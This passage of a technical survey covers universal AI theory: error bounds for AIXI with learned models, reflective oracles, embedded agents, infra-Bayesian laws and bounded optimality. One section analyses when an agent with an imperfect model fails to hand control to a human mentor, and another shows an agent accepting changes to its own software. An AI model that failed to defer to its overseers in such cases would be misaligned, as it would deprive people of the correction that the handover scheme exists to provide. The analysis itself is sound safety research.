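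In Suwandi's exact statement, the factor at each prediction is the policy ratio times the ratio of the environment's current posterior weight to its prior weight. An environment's rarity therefore matters only to the extent that the history has revealed the environment. If nothing reveals the environment before any of the predictions that count, the total penalty is at most of order κ · η, with no factor of 2ᴷ. This condition always holds in an episode of one cycle. In longer episodes, the bound can fail even if the rare action comes before the revelation, because any prediction made after both has the full product.

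These theorems assume finite episodes and probabilities that sum to one. AIXI's mixture loses some probability at every step, so anyone applying the theorems to AIXI would first have to decide what the missing probability means. The theorems also take η as given. If the mixture includes every computable sequence, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded as episodes get longer, for much the same reason that Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable. A limited memory also sets a minimum for η. If a source repeats an earlier fair coin toss and the network has forgotten the toss, the network loses one bit that no further training can recover.

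### Planning with a flawed model

Poor predictions matter to an agent only if they change what it does. Suwandi considers an agent that chooses the best policy according to its learned model, with total returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Compared with the best policy for the exact mixture, it loses at most

√(2 ln 2 · κ · η)

where κ now has to cover both policies. With η at 0.001, this is 0.04 if κ is 1 and 0.37 if κ is 100. Above a κ of about 720 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

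No factor of 2ᴷ appears here because the loss is averaged over the whole mixture. The agent can still lose all its reward in a single environment. Suppose two equally likely environments reward opposite buttons, so that both buttons have the same expected reward under the exact mixture. The slightest error in the learned model can then make the agent switch buttons. It loses all its reward in one environment and gains the same amount in the other, so the average loss is zero.

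Planning can also lead the agent to choose actions that its model overrates. In another of Suwandi's examples, adapted here to twenty cycles, the agent makes twenty choices between 0 and 1 and then may receive a reward of 1. Every sequence of choices has a 1/2 chance of the reward, except twenty zeros, which has a 1/4 chance. The learned model is correct except that it gives twenty zeros a 3/4 chance. If the training data came from random choices, this mistake raises the average loss by less than a millionth of a bit. But the planner compares all the sequences and picks twenty zeros because the model rates it highest, so its expected reward is 1/4 instead of 1/2. A preference for simple action sequences would not have prevented this, because twenty zeros is easy to describe.

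If the old policy never tried some action, κ is infinite, so Suwandi gives a second bound on the error in a policy's estimated value. This bound is the probability of entering a poorly covered branch plus a square-root term for the other branches. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of entering a poorly covered branch and κ is at most 10 elsewhere, the error is at most 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07.

Designers therefore need data from more environments and data on more actions. Training on more environments makes each important one less rare, but it doesn't show what happens after actions that nobody took. For any policy, κ is at most one divided by the fraction of training episodes that follow the policy from beginning to end, so if a tenth of the episodes follow it, κ is at most 10. It is hard to include such episodes for a policy that the agent will choose only after training.

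### Knowing when to hand over control

Some proposals for safe agents rely on the exact mixture's values. In Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, the agent hands control to a mentor when the best value it can expect falls below a threshold. Suwandi asks under what conditions an agent with a learned model would hand over control at the same moments.

The approximate and exact versions are certain to make the same decision only if the true value is further from the threshold than the possible error. That error grows with the range of returns, and Golden Handcuffs deliberately includes very negative ones. If returns run from −9 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, an error of 0.07 becomes 0.7. If designers raise the threshold by the possible error, the agent will make every handover the exact version would have made, but also some unnecessary ones.

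The guarantee is weakest in unusual situations, where a mentor is likely to be needed most. An η of 0.001 for whole episodes allows the model's predictions to be off by a full bit after a history that occurs in one training episode out of a thousand. The model could give a probability of 1/2 to something that is certain to happen. The guarantee doesn't cover histories that never occurred in training.

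Even if the learned agent hands over control at the same times as the exact agent, it may be unsafe while it keeps control. In the example with two opposite buttons, both agents would keep control under a threshold of zero, since both expect a reward of at least 1/2. In one of the two environments, the exact agent then always succeeds and the learned agent always fails.

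## What if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Most of the guarantees for AIXI and related agents hold only if the agent's prior gives the true environment positive weight. Leike calls this the realizable setting, where the source of the data is unknown but belongs to a known, countable class. AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI, so a world that contains AIXI is not in its class.

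Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. To the first player, the second is part of the environment. Since no program can compute the second player's choices after every history, the true environment isn't among the first player's hypotheses, and the limit on its total prediction error no longer applies. The first player may still predict well if one of its hypotheses closely imitates the second player, but nothing guarantees this.

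Computable agents have this problem too. An agent that considers all environments needing up to a million steps per cycle takes far more than a million steps to compare them, so it is not among them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

### An agent outside its world

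Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Events in the world can give AIXI new percepts, but it assumes they cannot overwrite its policy. People often compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing the game is simulating them. Researchers call a real AI system embedded because it runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, and the laws of physics govern its calculations too.

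The assumption can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per cycle by sorting parcels, and its discount factor is 0.9, so carrying on is worth 10. Someone offers it a single reward of 5, in place of that cycle's usual 1, if it lets them install worse software that will earn 0.5 per cycle. AIXI's formula assumes it will keep choosing the best actions afterwards.

value by the formula: 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14

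value in fact: 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5

The robot accepts, although refusing would have been better. AIXI could still reach the right decision indirectly. Its hypotheses include environments in which the reward drops to 0.5 after the installation whatever the agent does, and it might have learned to favour one of these by watching other robots. But none of its hypotheses is that the world has changed how the agent chooses.

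### Players who have to predict each other

Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, hold Bayesian beliefs about each other's strategies and always play a best response to those beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if all the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use.

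The condition is hard to meet because each player's best response must be among the strategies that the other players consider possible. Leike and colleagues give an example where it can be met, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but switch to permanent defection once the other player defects. Against any mixture of these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That response is also one of the strategies they consider, so the players can have a grain of truth.

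Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player who has just defected for the first time considers making up for it by cooperating in the next two rounds. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the player gets nothing for one round and then cooperation resumes, for a discounted total of 27. If not, the player gets nothing for two rounds and the total is 8.1. Defecting forever yields 10, so making up is better once the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds about 10 per cent. No strategy in the class makes up in this way. Adding one that does would create new best responses, which would have to be added in turn.

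Very small and very large classes fail for other reasons. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give each of them a positive weight. The class of computable strategies is countable, but best responses to a mixture over all of it are generally uncomputable and therefore outside the class, as with AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 22 years to find the first rich class that works.

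### Reflective oracles

The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 on this input with probability above p?" The program may toss coins and query the oracle, so some questions concern the oracle's own answers. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

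The random answers prevent a paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may give any answer. Every reflective oracle has to answer this question yes or no with equal probability.

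The oracle also handles programs that never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In between, its answers switch from yes to no at some point, say 0.37, which is used as the probability of a 1. This fills in the missing probability that complicates AIXI's mixture. An agent can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ten questions locate it to within 0.001.

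Leike and colleagues take as their class all the environments that such programs generate, with the gaps filled in by the oracle. The Bayesian mixture over this class is itself a member. So is a best response to it. If two actions have values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, the agent can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [V(α) − V(β) + 1]

and ask whether this is above 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes α. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, and either answer gives an optimal action. A world containing several such agents is therefore on each agent's list.

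Fallenstein and colleagues' original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a search that approaches one in the limit. The search lists all possible questions and starts with candidate oracles that answer only the first few, with rounded probabilities. For example, there are 729 candidates for the first three questions if probabilities are rounded to eighths. The search runs the programs that the questions are about for a limited number of steps and discards any candidate whose answers contradict what the programs have output so far. It then extends a surviving candidate by one question, with finer rounding, and backtracks if no extension passes the same check.

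The search can't run out of candidates, because rounding off a true reflective oracle always gives one that passes. Each level has only finitely many candidates to go back to, so every answer changes only finitely many times. The oracle is therefore limit computable, and so are the agents that use it. No one has proved this for exact AIXI. The random answers also keep the oracle this weak, because they hide enough information that it can't be used to solve the halting problem.

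### What the players learn

With this class, Wyeth and colleagues could apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If Bayesian players know the repeated game they are in, and their prior covers every strategy that uses the oracle, their play gets close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays close. In matching pennies, if the players care little about later rounds, each comes to show heads about half the time. This randomness comes from the oracle, which answers at random when both sides of the coin look equally good.

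Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that this could not happen. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young imagined adding a tiny random amount to each reward. Two actions would then almost never be exactly equal in value, so rational players would never randomise, and each would become predictable to an opponent who could exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the argument depends on rewards that can be any real number, whereas their class of games is countable. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it means that the players' beliefs have to be very finely tuned.

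A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies whose dogmatic priors lead them to expect a permanent loss of reward if they change policy. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds out of three. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries because of the loss it expects.

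Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, overcomes this. If all the players use it over the oracle's class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response converges to one. They don't need to know at the start that other players exist. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, since the players never learn what would have happened in other situations.

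The weakest assumption is that all the agents share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they fill in missing probabilities differently, so agents with different oracles may no longer be among each other's hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for one agent predicting itself.

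### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that avoids AIXI's search through every possible future. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI keeps a second Bayesian mixture, over policies, and updates it according to how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later actions follow these predictions. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing exactly what they will do.

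Self-prediction can go wrong in the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0.6 and a risky one that either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. With two cycles left, AIXI tries the risky action because it knows it will choose the better action after seeing the result. Suppose Self-AIXI believes it will do so only with probability q, and will otherwise take the safe action whatever the result.

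risky first: 0.5 + q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.6 = 1.1 + 0.2q

safe first: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

If q is below 1/2, the agent chooses the safe action. It underestimates itself, because it would certainly choose the risky action again after seeing that action yield a reward of 1. But even if the agent faces a fresh choice of this kind every two cycles, it never takes the risky action, so it never sees how it would respond.

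Catt and colleagues' results suggest that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour, but Wyeth and colleagues point to gaps in the argument. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies it considers, without constructing such a class, although reflective oracles provide one. The proof also needs a technical condition on behaviour off the agent's usual path, which nobody has shown to hold for any choice of classes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids these assumptions by making Self-AIXI act at random at a small fixed rate, and proves that the agent then becomes optimal up to a small error. In the example, an occasional random choice of the risky action would correct the agent's beliefs about itself.

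### One program for the agent and the world

Self-AIXI still assumes that one program generates its actions and an independent one generates its percepts. Hutter mentioned a more radical option in 2003, which is to treat the actions as random too and let a single universal distribution cover the whole history. Researchers generally took it for granted that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they carried one out. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. If ξ now stands for the probability of a whole sequence of actions and percepts, the agent predicts a percept e after history h and action a with

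ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a)

When joint AIXI takes an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action likely, so it treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

The test case is the environment mentioned earlier that returns each action as the next percept. AIXI learns it quickly, because by dominance the probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below that environment's prior weight. Wyeth and Hutter build on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that joint AIXI has no such lower bound. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. The sequence can't be computable, because then one program could generate the entire history, including the actions, and that program would have its own prior weight.

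Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one removes the failure. The predictions then converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the actions. The failure therefore arose because the distribution kept giving substantial probability to there being no next symbol, not because it favoured the wrong percept. For example, if it gives 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to there being no next symbol, rescaling raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.98.

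It is not known whether anything similar holds in environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever harm itself in this way. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, but joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the damaging sequence.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

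### What changes when similar agents meet

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, extends self-prediction to a theory of several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about universes, where a universe is a joint law for everything that happens, including the agent's own behaviour. If an agent thinks other agents resemble it, it can then treat its own actions as evidence about them. Agents may be alike because they share an origin, like two copies of one AI model or two animals that share genes, or because they independently found the same solution to a similar task.

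An agent that prefers short programs has reason to take such resemblance seriously. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits describes the agent. Adding a second agent that runs a particular unrelated program of the same length takes about 1,000 more bits, while adding one that runs the first agent's program may take only 20. The prior probability that the second agent is a copy is then around one in a million. A few dozen matching choices could still make a copy likely, if an agent that wasn't a copy would have had an even chance of choosing differently each time.

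The effect on behaviour is clearest when two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends it. Suppose, however, that the agent assigns probability p to the other making the same choice.

cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating looks better once p exceeds 5/7. Two agents certain that they are alike both cooperate and get 3 each, whereas two conventional players get 1 each.

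This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most glad to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. Its defenders reply that the agent's choice does not affect the copy's, so defecting still gains 1 or 2 points. In the earlier prize and frog example, treating a choice as evidence was plainly an error, because the agent's random pick had nothing to do with where the prize was. The case of the copies is harder to dismiss, because the same calculation produces both choices. Philosophers still disagree about this case, and Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents.

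Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with two other concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the true links. They prove that their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth, which reflective oracles are used to provide. This does not guarantee that the agents' beliefs about the links are true. Two agents may cooperate forever because each believes that the other would match a defection, and so never find out whether it would.

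### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Reflective oracles put the truth back among the agent's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach instead assumes the truth is missing from them, as it must be for any agent with a limited set of hypotheses in a complicated world.

An agent that does well in every world it considers can fail badly in one it doesn't. Suppose an agent loses 1 each time it takes a bad action, and considers only worlds in which each observation is an independent toss of a possibly biased coin. Its policy is to take the bad action as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and then never again. In a coin-tossing world, it takes at most about 2.2 bad actions on average before the alternation breaks, so by the usual standards the policy is nearly perfect. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action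 forever.

Kosoy replaces complete environments with what infra-Bayesians call laws. A law is a set of environments that agree on some regularity and differ freely otherwise. "Every second observation is 0" is a law that leaves the other observations open. To evaluate a policy π under a law Λ, the agent assumes the worst environment that the law allows:

value of π under Λ = the lowest V(π, ν) for any ν in Λ

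Suppose a law specifies that Left gives a reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and Right with a probability of 0.5. The agent chooses Right, because Left's probability could be as low as 0.4. If the agent considers several laws, it can give them prior weights and maximise the weighted average of their worst cases.

The agent's regret under a law is the gap between its own worst-case performance and the best worst-case performance that any policy could achieve. If the regret is small and the real world obeys the law, the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that best worst case, even if none of its hypotheses describes the real world completely. Kosoy has proved that agents can achieve low regret for any countable collection of laws with finitely many states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Like other agents, they can't guarantee low regret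 in worlds with permanent traps.

A rough law can protect an agent even when the agent can't describe its world exactly. Suppose the agent also loses 1 whenever it observes a 1, and the world shows a 1 in every cycle whose number is not divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25. This happens in about 61 per cent of cycles. No law with finitely many states captures this pattern exactly, but such a law can require a 0 in every cycle whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. Under this law, a sensible policy loses at most 0.67 per cycle. A policy that took the bad action in every cycle of this world would lose 1.61 per cycle. Its regret would be large, so an agent that has learned the law can't follow that policy.

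The guarantee is much weaker in a world milder than the law's worst case. Suppose an agent knows that touching a hot stove causes a loss of 1, and that everything else causes a total loss of between 0 and 10 per cycle. It touches the stove in any cycle that follows one in which the other losses were below 5. In the worst possible world, the other losses total 10 in every cycle, so the agent never touches the stove. Triggering a touch would add a loss of 1 but remove more than 5 from the other losses. The policy therefore has no regret. But in a world where nothing else goes wrong, the agent touches the stove in every cycle after the first.

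The obvious fix, adding laws that limit the average loss from everything else, doesn't work. If such a law covers a fixed number of cycles, a world whose good and bad periods keep getting longer will violate it. A law that covers the agent's whole life has to refer to the discount factor. The definition of learning doesn't allow this, because it holds the laws fixed while the discount factor approaches one.

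Touching the stove could sometimes be reasonable exploration, since a rich enough collection of laws will include some under which touching it brings reward. A sensible algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible law of that kind, but an algorithm can meet the limit on regret without being this selective. The approach still improves on ordinary guarantees, which do not apply when the true world is not among the hypotheses. The size of the improvement depends on finding a collection of laws detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen but simple enough for a limited agent to use, and it is not known whether such a collection exists.

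### Agents much smaller than their world

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. Researchers usually model this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power by hand. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world.

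One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite its simple rule, the grid can simulate any computer. An agent in this world is a finite patch of cells that receives inputs and produces outputs at its edge. A patch of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, while the world around it has infinitely many. However large the agent grows, it cannot produce every behaviour.

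Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such a patch is equivalent to an ordinary agent that acts on a separate environment it can only partly observe. The dualist picture can thus accurately describe an embedded agent, as long as nothing except its inputs affects its internal state. That condition fails when, for example, someone replaces the robot's software.

Lewandowski and colleagues don't give their agent an external reward. It maximises what they call interactivity:

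K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past as input. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable. The table gives approximate values, in bits, for the next 1,000 bits of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Complexity alone | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
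|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats 0 forever | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | Near 0 |
| Repeats 1,000 earlier coin tosses | 1,000 | Near 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, though they admit that this thesis is speculative and philosophical. The last row gives a reason to doubt it, since reciting a memorised string hardly counts as adapting.

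They prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For the second result, they use a practical version of the measure, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and it scores zero. This result therefore follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not show that an agent seeking ordinary rewards must keep learning forever.

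In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that it could predict only by learning. Deep nonlinear networks with the widely used ReLU units soon failed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks kept going by producing a slowly changing wave. They scored higher with more layers, but greater width helped only slightly.

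## What should an agent with limited time, memory and foresight do?

AIXI considers every computable environment and plans to the end of its horizon. A real agent can hold only so many hypotheses, look only so far ahead and compute for only so long, and imitating AIXI on a smaller scale may not be the best use of its resources. Four theories propose standards for agents with these limits. Each drops some of AIXI's requirements but still makes some idealised assumptions.

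| Theory | What it idealises | What it lets fall short | What it calls rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational optimism | Finding the best plan for each hypothesis | Number of hypotheses, length of plans | Acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence allows |
| Bounded optimality | A designer who knows how likely each environment is and can find the best program | The agent's speed and memory | Running the best program the machine can run |
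| Priced computation | A known exchange rate between thought and reward | The amount of thinking | The best balance between reward and the cost of thinking |
| Bounded inductive rationality | An endless series of decisions to learn from | Mathematical knowledge, foresight | Testing every quick hypothesis again and again, and following those that prove reliable |

Under the first three theories, an agent with unlimited time, memory and foresight should maximise expected reward. The fourth starts from a different requirement, but its agents also learn to pick the option with the highest expected reward where that is easy to calculate.

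### Optimism in place of foresight

Take the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 0.6 and a risky one that always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and suppose the agent has 1,000 steps to go. An agent that plans only one step ahead compares 0.6 with 0.5, plays safe every time and earns 600. Trying the risky action once and then keeping to the better of the two is worth

½ × 1,000 + ½ × (0 + 999 × 0.6) ≈ 800

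Planning two steps ahead would be enough here, but the benefits of many experiments come much later. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) illustrates the problem with the 2011 approximation of AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the effective horizon is about 100,000 steps, but the agent can feasibly search only to the end of the current episode, such as one game of Pac-Man out of a thousand. In a known environment, playing each game as well as possible would be optimal. In an unknown one, the agent has no reason to try anything that would only help in later games, so its designers added random moves.

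Sunehag and Hutter propose optimism instead. The agent keeps a finite set of hypotheses, finds the best plan under each, and follows the one with the highest value. In the example, an optimist that plans only one step ahead tries the risky action because one of its two hypotheses gives that action a reward of 1. If the action pays 0, the agent discards that hypothesis and takes the safe action from then on. It earns about 800 on average.

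An optimist breaks the strict axioms that lead to AIXI, under which an agent is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse. Sunehag and Hutter replace them with four looser ones:

- The agent either accepts or rejects every bet, and never both.
- If it rejects a bet, it accepts the reverse, but it may also accept both sides.
- If it rejects two bets, it rejects their sum, and any positive multiple of either.
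- It rejects any bet that is certain to lose.

They prove that such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability assignments. Apart from borderline cases, it accepts a bet if at least one of them gives the bet a positive expected value. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the axioms gives a rational pessimist, which accepts a bet only if all the assignments favour it. The infra-Bayesian agents described earlier are cautious in a similar way.

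Suppose a commuter thinks the chance that the bus will be on time could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. An optimistic commuter accepts both of the earlier $2-against-$3 bets, for and against the bus being on time, although together they are certain to lose $1. Sunehag and Hutter give two reasons why this need not be a mistake. The agent takes one action at a time, so it never holds both bets at once. And if the agent can see the outcome only by taking a bet, accepting is the only way to learn. But if the bus is on time half the time, each of these bets loses 50 cents on average until the commuter's records rule out the more extreme probabilities.

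Optimism and maximising expected reward can lead to different choices when one option gives a reward between 0.7 and 0.8 and another gives one between 0.2 and 0.85. With uniform beliefs over these ranges, the expected rewards are 0.75 and 0.525, so an agent that maximises immediate expected reward takes the first option. An optimistic agent may take the second because its reward could be as high as 0.85.

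Whether this is wise depends on how long the agent will go on choosing. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.75, and a single trial reveals what the second gives. The trial loses 0.225 of reward on average. The second option has a 15 per cent chance of being better, by 0.05 on average when it is, so the trial adds about 0.008 to the expected reward of each later step. It takes about 30 steps to make up the loss. An agent that could plan that far ahead would also try the second option. The optimist tries it without planning, but would also do so with five steps left, which is too few to make up the loss.

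Optimism is more selective than exploring whatever is most uncertain. An optimistic agent checks whether an option is as good as it might be, but doesn't try to find out whether a poor option is bad or very bad. An agent that explored whatever was most uncertain would prefer an option with rewards between 0 and 0.3 to one with rewards between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the first option's best result is worse than the second's worst. Sunehag and Hutter therefore consider BayesExp, the agent that sets aside periods for exploration, irrational.

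### Counting an optimist's mistakes

Suppose the true environment involves no chance and is one of N candidates. The optimist picks the most favourable candidate that fits its history and follows the best plan for it until a percept contradicts it. If the candidate survives for a whole effective horizon, the agent receives nearly all the reward it expected, which was at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment. A false hypothesis that never meets a contradiction therefore does no harm. The agent can fall short only in the horizon before a contradiction, and each contradiction eliminates at least one candidate. On the scale of a single reward, the number of cycles in which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum is at most

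(N − 1) · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

With 1,000 candidates, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, this bound is about 46,000 cycles. In general, no agent can avoid a bound that grows in proportion to N. For example, if one of 500 untested buttons gives a reward and the agent doesn't know which, it may have to try them all.

Sunehag and Hutter get much better bounds for environments built from laws. A law predicts some features of the next percept and leaves the others open. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws never contradict one another and together predict every feature. Suppose a panel has 20 lights, each of which is always on or always off. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible panels but only 40 laws, two for each light. The true panel obeys 20 of them, so the agent can meet at most 20 contradictions. With the same discount factor and ε, the bound falls from about 48 million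 cycles to about 920.

Here the agent could learn about all 20 lights from one look at the panel, so the figures only illustrate the counting. The benefit is real when the agent meets the features at different times, because a contradicted law eliminates every environment that relies on it. Sunehag and Hutter argue that practical general agents need such classes, with exponentially more environments than laws.

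When the environment involves chance, an unlucky run of observations may look like evidence against the true environment. The agent therefore discards a candidate only when the probability it assigned to the history falls below a small fraction z of the highest probability any candidate assigned. With N candidates, the risk of ever discarding the true environment is at most z(N − 1), which is about 1 per cent for 1,000 candidates and a z of one in 100,000. If the agent keeps the true environment, its value converges to the optimum.

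An agent with little memory can also start with a few hypotheses and add others over time. In one version for deterministic environments, the agent adds a hypothesis whenever its current ones have disagreed fewer times than a slowly growing limit. It eventually considers every environment on an infinite list and is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. Adding hypotheses slowly keeps the long-run error rate low, but the agent takes longer to add the true one.

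Optimism can partly offset the problems with universal priors. An agent can use several mixtures, each from a different universal machine that its designers consider natural, and act on whichever is most favourable. Its value converges to the optimum if every mixture gives the true environment some weight and, from some point on, at least one never underestimates the best achievable value. Ordinary AIXI also converges, but only if its single mixture meets both conditions.

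A false hypothesis can help to meet the second condition. Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor of six rooms. Its own room gives a reward of 0 per cycle, the next four give −1, and the last gives either 1 or −1, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the last room and returning if it is bad has an expected value of about −1.5, so the agent never goes, although the walk has a value of 3.1 if the room is good. If the agent gives a weight of 1 per cent to the false hypothesis that the last room gives a reward of 100 per cycle, it walks there and learns the room's actual reward.

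Like asymptotic optimality, these guarantees don't rule out disaster, and an optimistic agent is more likely than most to take a disastrous action that looks promising. Sunehag and Hutter reply that no agent can be sure of avoiding disaster in every environment, which is why they require rational choices as well as few errors. They also suggest a safeguard. The agent first excludes every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then is optimistic about the rest. This may exclude the best action, and when either of two buttons might lead to heaven or hell, it excludes both. The safeguard suits an agent with a few well-chosen hypotheses. AIXI could not use it, because every action leads to permanent punishment in some computable environment.

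### The best program for a given machine

An optimistic agent still has to find the best plan for each hypothesis, however long that takes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard that takes this time into account. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do in an interesting environment. Many AI systems of the time were instead designed to eventually find the action that was best when they started computing. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program could also calculate the ideal amount of computation for each decision, but this takes time too and is often harder than the decision itself.

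Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single actions or calculations. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

arg max(l) V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over all the programs that the machine M can run, E is a collection of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running the program. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so V already includes the cost of delay.

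Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs, a small fraction of which play legal chess. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournaments under the usual time limits. That program may play a poor move in some positions and still be rational by this standard, because avoiding the mistake would take more time or memory than it is worth.

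Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can run several recognition rules, some quick and rough and others slow and accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate rule that has finished. If it knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the single most accurate rule that finishes in time. If each second of running time carries the same penalty, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty.

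With irregular arrivals, a sequence of rules can do better. Suppose one rule is right 60 per cent of the time and takes one second, another is right 90 per cent of the time and takes five, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The value of each program is its chance of sorting a letter correctly:

quick rule alone: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

slow rule alone: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

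quick rule, then slow: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

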